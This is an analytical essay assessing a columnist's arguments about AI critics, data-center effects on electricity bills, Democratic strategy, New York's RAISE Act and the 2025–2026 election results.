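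In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave the idea its famous name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. A stochastic parrot joins words according to how often they occur together, without regard to meaning. Much of the paper is about other harms, including the energy that training uses and the prejudices in text that developers collect but don't examine.

There are good replies to the argument about meaning. Bender and Koller limited it to systems trained on form alone and allowed that other kinds of data could teach some meaning. Developers now also train models on images, and on programs whose results a computer marks as right or wrong, so the premise no longer describes the leading models. Even text may teach more than Bender and Koller thought. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board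 game Othello. They could then read the position of the pieces from the model's internal numbers, and when they altered those numbers, the model's next moves changed to suit the altered board. This is evidence against the idea that a model trained on sequences learns only which symbols tend to follow which, though Othello is a tiny world with fixed rules and the result doesn't prove that a chatbot knows what a bear is.

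Bender can hold her position on meaning whatever the models achieve, because a proof can be correct even if its author didn't understand it. But the octopus story also includes the prediction that such a system will fail on problems unlike those in its data. That prediction now looks poor, at least in mathematics, because a model that settles an open conjecture has done something new.

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna examine the industry's sales talk. They expect AI to make jobs worse more often than it replaces them. They are more careful on this point than Heer, and the employment figures for experienced workers fit their view better than his.

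Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has a different objection. He accepts that language models are useful for some things but thinks they are unreliable by nature, because they generalize from examples and do poorly on cases unlike those examples. A calculator, by contrast, applies the same rule exactly to any number. Marcus wants systems that combine learning from examples with following exact rules, which he calls neurosymbolic AI. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he argued that recent models had improved largely because developers let them run ordinary computer code.

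This defense has some merit, and proofs verified by checking software could be cited to support it. But the software only accepts or rejects a proof that the language model had to find. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad while working in plain language.

One of Marcus's forecasts also looks doubtful. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on five things AI would not be able to do by 2029, including turning ordinary written proofs into a form that a computer can check. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents under one researcher did this for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Marcus specified arbitrary proofs, so a few famous cases don't quite settle it. His list also included working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

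Marcus's doubts about OpenAI's finances follow from his view of the technology. If the models remain unreliable, businesses won't pay much for them, and if several companies sell similar models, competition will lower prices further. Better models would therefore weaken Marcus's financial argument more directly than Heer's.

### What would change if the models were excellent

If an AI did an accountant's work reliably for a hundredth of the salary, Marcus's central complaint would no longer apply, and Bender's would matter mostly to philosophers and linguists. Heer would have to drop his remark about low quality. But his claim about jobs, made in the same sentence, would be much stronger than it is today, when the evidence supports it only in part. His worry about a few rich owners with friends in government would also be much stronger.

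Heer implies an argument that the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, states outright in *Artificial Power*. The institute holds that the industry's path will disenfranchise much of the public "whether or not the technology even works well", and adds that it often doesn't. Bender and Hanna share much of this concern, and their book discusses at length low-paid data workers and companies that take other people's writing. Those criticisms, like Heer's, would still apply if the models became excellent.

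Bender and Hanna disagree with Heer about AI safety. Heer faults New York's governor for rewriting a state AI safety bill in language the industry favored, and he plainly preferred the original. Bender and Hanna regard much of what is called "AI safety" as another form of hype, because warning that a product might end the world also advertises its power. They would rather have governments deal with harms already happening, such as surveillance and biased decisions about welfare or policing. Marcus's view is closer to Heer's. He told a Senate committee in 2023 that AI needed safety reviews before wide release, like those for new drugs. He thought so largely because he considered the models unreliable.

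## Voters, data centers and the Democratic Party

In the December column, Heer urges Democrats to use AI for "wedge politics", pressing an issue that divides the other party's voters from its leaders. He believes that voters want AI regulated and that Trump, who won in 2024 with working-class votes, has sided with the industry. The plan can work only if both are true. Heer blames Democratic leaders for giving up the chance because they follow the industry's money.

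Heer's claim about Trump is easy to support. On 11 December 2025, the day before the column appeared, Trump signed an executive order meant to override state AI laws. Heer doesn't mention the order, though it is better evidence than anything he quotes about Trump's friendships with technology executives.

Heer's source on public opinion is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, and he reports it accurately. Sixty-four percent of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Forty-three percent thought AI was more likely to harm than benefit them personally, 24 percent thought the reverse, and a third were unsure. Fifty-eight percent were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little, and 21 percent that it would regulate too much.

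The survey is a good one, because Pew questioned 5,410 adults from a panel that it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. But Pew conducted it from 12 to 18 August 2024, sixteen months before Heer used the results and before Trump's second term and most of the public fight over data centers.

Heer leaves out two findings that matter for his argument. Fifty-five percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats feared too little regulation of AI, so Republican voters differ from their party's leaders in the way a wedge issue requires. But Pew Research Center found that 62 percent of adults, and 70 percent of Republicans, had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. A Democrat who promises these voters regulation is offering something most of them doubt the government can deliver.

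Heer also writes that working-class voters are especially wary, but the Pew figures he quotes don't divide people by class. He could have taken better evidence from an article he quotes at length, The New Republic's *Americans Hate AI. Will the Democrats Join Them?*, by the former Rhode Island legislator Aaron Regunberg. It cites a Quinnipiac poll from April 2025 in which people earning less than $50,000 thought, by two to one, that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, while most wealthy respondents expected the opposite.

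Voters can distrust AI without basing their vote on it. People will give a pollster an opinion about AI even if they never think about it at election time. AI ranks low when pollsters ask voters to name the most important issue. In November 2026, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters chose the economy and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. If AI sways most voters, it will probably be through something they already care about, most obviously their electricity bills.

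### How a data center can raise a household's bill

Heer writes that data centers "drive up electrical bills by sucking up so much energy" but doesn't explain how their energy use raises bills. It can do so in two main ways.

One way data centers can raise electricity bills is by raising the price of power. In much of the United States, utilities buy electricity in a regional market. When demand rises, more expensive power stations have to run, which raises the price for every buyer. Some grid operators also hold auctions in which they pay power stations to be available when demand peaks. PJM runs the grid in New Jersey, Virginia, Ohio and all or part of ten other states. In its auction for the year beginning in June 2025, the price rose from about $29 to about $270 per megawatt-day. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the auction's $14.7 billion cost to existing and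 expected data centers.

The other way is through lines, substations and other equipment, whose cost utilities usually divide among all their customers. Suppose a utility serves a million households and has fixed costs of $1 billion a year, so each household pays $1,000 toward them. Then a data center opens that uses as much power as 250,000 homes. If the existing equipment can serve it, the same $1 billion is spread over the equivalent of 1.25 million homes, and each household's share falls to $800. But if the utility has to spend another $500 million a year on new equipment and charges everyone at the same rate, each household pays $1,200. If the data center covers the extra $500 million itself, no household pays more than before.

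A data center can raise or lower its neighbors' bills, depending on how much spare capacity the grid has and who pays for any that must be added. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that electricity prices had recently tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster. Fuel prices, storm damage and the replacement of old lines also push bills up. Heer's sentence is fair for the PJM region in 2025 but too simple as a general rule.

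### The elections of November 2025

Heer quotes Regunberg at length as evidence that the issue wins votes. Regunberg called the November 2025 results "the first concrete proof of the potency of an anti-AI message". In New Jersey, Mikie Sherrill won the governorship after closing her campaign with a pledge to freeze electricity rates. In Virginia, Abigail Spanberger won after promising to make data centers "pay their own way", and John McAuliff won a seat in the state legislature by campaigning almost entirely against their growth. In Georgia, two Democrats won about 60 percent of the vote to beat Republican members of the Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities.

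The two governors' races are weak evidence of how voters feel about AI. Both states had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, and Virginians have elected a governor from the party opposed to the president in every election but one since 1977. Trump's job cuts and a long government shutdown had also hit northern Virginia's many federal workers hard. Sherrill's pledge was about electricity rates, and a voter could welcome it without having any view of AI.

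Georgia is a much better case. Trump had carried the state a year earlier, and the commission mainly deals with what people pay for power. But Georgians had other reasons to be angry about their bills, including two nuclear reactors at Plant Vogtle that the state's main utility finished years late and billions of dollars over budget. The results show that electricity prices were a strong issue for Democrats. The claim that voters were rejecting AI itself is mostly Regunberg's interpretation, which Heer adopts without testing.

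### Jeffries and his commission

Heer gives two examples of Democratic surrender, both only days old when he wrote. The first is the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, which House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries announced on 9 December 2025. Heer quotes the journalist David Dayen's complaint that Jeffries had appointed the caucus's "most right-wing pro-business member" and a friend of Big Tech from Silicon Valley.

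Heer then describes Josh Gottheimer, one of the three co-chairs, as a New York representative who owns more than $40 million in Microsoft stock. Gottheimer actually represents New Jersey's 5th district. Heer's stock figure is also more precise than the one in *The Democrats’ New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (Shaw and Moore, 2025), which puts his stock in several technology giants at "up to tens of millions of dollars". Members of Congress report their holdings in broad ranges, so an exact total is hard to establish.

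Gottheimer has a conflict of interest at either figure. He used to work for Microsoft, as the Revolving Door Project (2026) pointed out in a letter of protest to Jeffries. In July 2025 he helped introduce a bill requiring financial regulators to set up "AI Innovation Labs", where firms could try out AI products under looser rules. Someone with that much money in the industry is a poor choice to lead a party's work on regulating it, even if his views are sincere.

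The Democratic leaders described the commission differently. In *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (Office of Zoe Lofgren, 2025), Jeffries praised the "brilliance and ingenuity of the innovation community" but also said Congress had to stop "bad actors" from using AI to harm Americans. Valerie Foushee, another co-chair, promised "clear, enforceable rules of the road". They argued that Republicans had abandoned a bipartisan task force and that Congress needed expertise before it could legislate well. This is a reasonable case for a commission, though it doesn't explain the choice of Gottheimer. Heer goes too far in saying that Jeffries and his colleagues are "almost as enamored of AI as Trump is", since Trump was trying to stop states from regulating AI at all.

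The commission's later record is mixed. In June 2026 its co-chairs refused to support a draft AI bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The Office of Ted Lieu's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) said the draft did not meet "the enormity of the moment". This objection suggests that the co-chairs have not surrendered, although rejecting a draft is easier than writing one. Two months later, Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) reported that the party still had no stated vision for AI and called this "a failure of leadership".

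### Hochul and the RAISE Act

Heer's other example is New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which covers frontier models, the most powerful AI systems. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. In early December, Governor Kathy Hochul crossed out its text and substituted wording almost identical to a weaker California law, SB 53, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported. Heer quotes Dayen's account in *The American Prospect*, which adds that the technology interests that favored this wording had recently held fundraisers for her.

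Heer was right about what Hochul proposed, but he wrote during negotiations. In the week after his column, legislators won back some of what she had removed. She then signed the bill on 19 December, on the condition that they amend it the next year.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a serious safety incident | Within 72 hours, including imminent threats | Within 72 hours, including incidents a company reasonably believes have occurred |
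| Models found to be unsafe | Developers may not release them | No ban on release |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Set by the cost of computing | Set by annual revenue above $500 million |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, and Hochul had first proposed the same deadline for New York. New York's law also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the bill's sponsors treated the signing as a victory. One of them, Alex Bores, said they had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". Bores had reason to want more, since a political fund backed by technology investors was spending millions against him. Hochul signed the final amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect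 on 1 January 2027.

Hochul said that matching California created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). Her argument has some merit, because companies can comply more easily with two similar laws than with two different ones, and Trump was attacking state laws as a confusing patchwork. But it doesn't explain cutting the maximum fines by 90%, and the ban on releasing unsafe models was the strongest part of the bill.

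It is harder to say whether the fundraisers influenced her. The timing looks bad but doesn't establish a motive. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* cites sources who said her changes went further than New York's technology lobby, Tech:NYC, had asked for. Larger donors elsewhere may have wanted more, or she may have had her own reasons for copying California. "Surrender" was a fair word for her first proposal, but the law she signed is a compromise on terms that mostly suit the industry.

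### The midterms of 2026

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were a far bigger test. Democrats won both houses of Congress and took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centers, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). In South Carolina, Annie Andrews unseated Darline Graham, a Republican senator who had received $4.5 million from AI interests. Andrews's advertisements called her "Data Center Darline". Trump had written that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor".

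Newsweek also rated members of Congress on AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "boosters" of the industry. That number means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who won. Republicans in Congress favored data centers on average, so most of the losers would have been supporters even if no one had lost a seat over the issue.

Local ballot measures are better evidence because they carry no party label. Voters approved limits on data centers in 40 of 41 cases, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The University of Massachusetts survey researchers who wrote the article had questioned 1,000 adults in August. Sixty-five percent opposed data centers in their own communities, as did 52 percent of Republicans. When the researchers asked why, 28 percent mentioned the environment and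 15 percent their quality of life.

These results support Heer's belief that the issue crosses party lines. They also suggest that much of the opposition is to living near a large, noisy building that uses a lot of water. In Texas, Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat elected agriculture commissioner since 1986, credited his win to his promise to fight data centers and said ranchers everywhere had worried about their water. People can object to such a building while using ChatGPT every day, and a vote to keep it out of town doesn't show what they think about rules for AI models.

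No one knows how many seats the data center issue won. Associated Press' *AI data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that data centers were not among most voters' top concerns, though they often merged with the argument over the cost of living. In *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (2026), even Pat Garofalo, who campaigns against corporate power, first lists other reasons to expect a Democratic win: high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm swing against the president's party. He finds the size of the win more surprising, and data centers may account for some of that.

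Republicans saw the danger too. *The GOP's Data Center Panic* (Elliott, 2026) reports that by August, those in Texas, Michigan and Florida were hurrying to join the backlash. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have kept households from paying for grid upgrades that data centers require. The bill failed, and Husted lost his bid for reelection. With Trump still praising the industry, these Republicans had trouble changing sides convincingly, much as Heer's argument would predict.

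### Winning elections and passing laws

*The Nation* set out its own position in an editorial of 7 April 2026, *The Nation Is Siding With Humanity* (vanden Heuvel and Nichols, 2026). In it, the magazine's editor and executive editor share Heer's concern about billionaires and complain of Trump's allies "in both political parties". But they are warmer than Heer toward the technology, which they say has "huge potential to benefit humanity" in science and medicine. They oppose Trump's plan to override state laws and write approvingly of a bill by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a national moratorium on building data centers, whereas Heer's column calls for taming the industry without saying which rules would do it.

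Other Democrats have since proposed stronger rules for the models themselves. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes a revised bill from Trahan and another from Senator Adam Schiff, neither of which is law. Both would create a federal regulator able to block dangerous models. Schiff's would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which goes further than the ban Hochul struck from the RAISE Act.

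Heer closed by predicting that Democrats could not win on AI without new leaders. This failed as an election prediction within eleven months, when Democrats won with Jeffries still leading them in the House and many of their candidates campaigning hard against data centers. American candidates largely choose their own message, but Heer treated the party as if its leaders decided it. Sitting politicians also change their positions when votes are at stake. In August, ABC News' *Governors' races are being increasingly buffeted by the toxic politics* (2026) found more governors doing so as public opinion turned.

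If winning means passing laws, it is too early to judge the forecast. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and Trump can veto its bills for two years after that. The Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach a vote, and they could satisfy many voters by making data centers pay for their own power lines without regulating the companies' models. Heer's suspicion of those leaders will matter most if they do no more than that.
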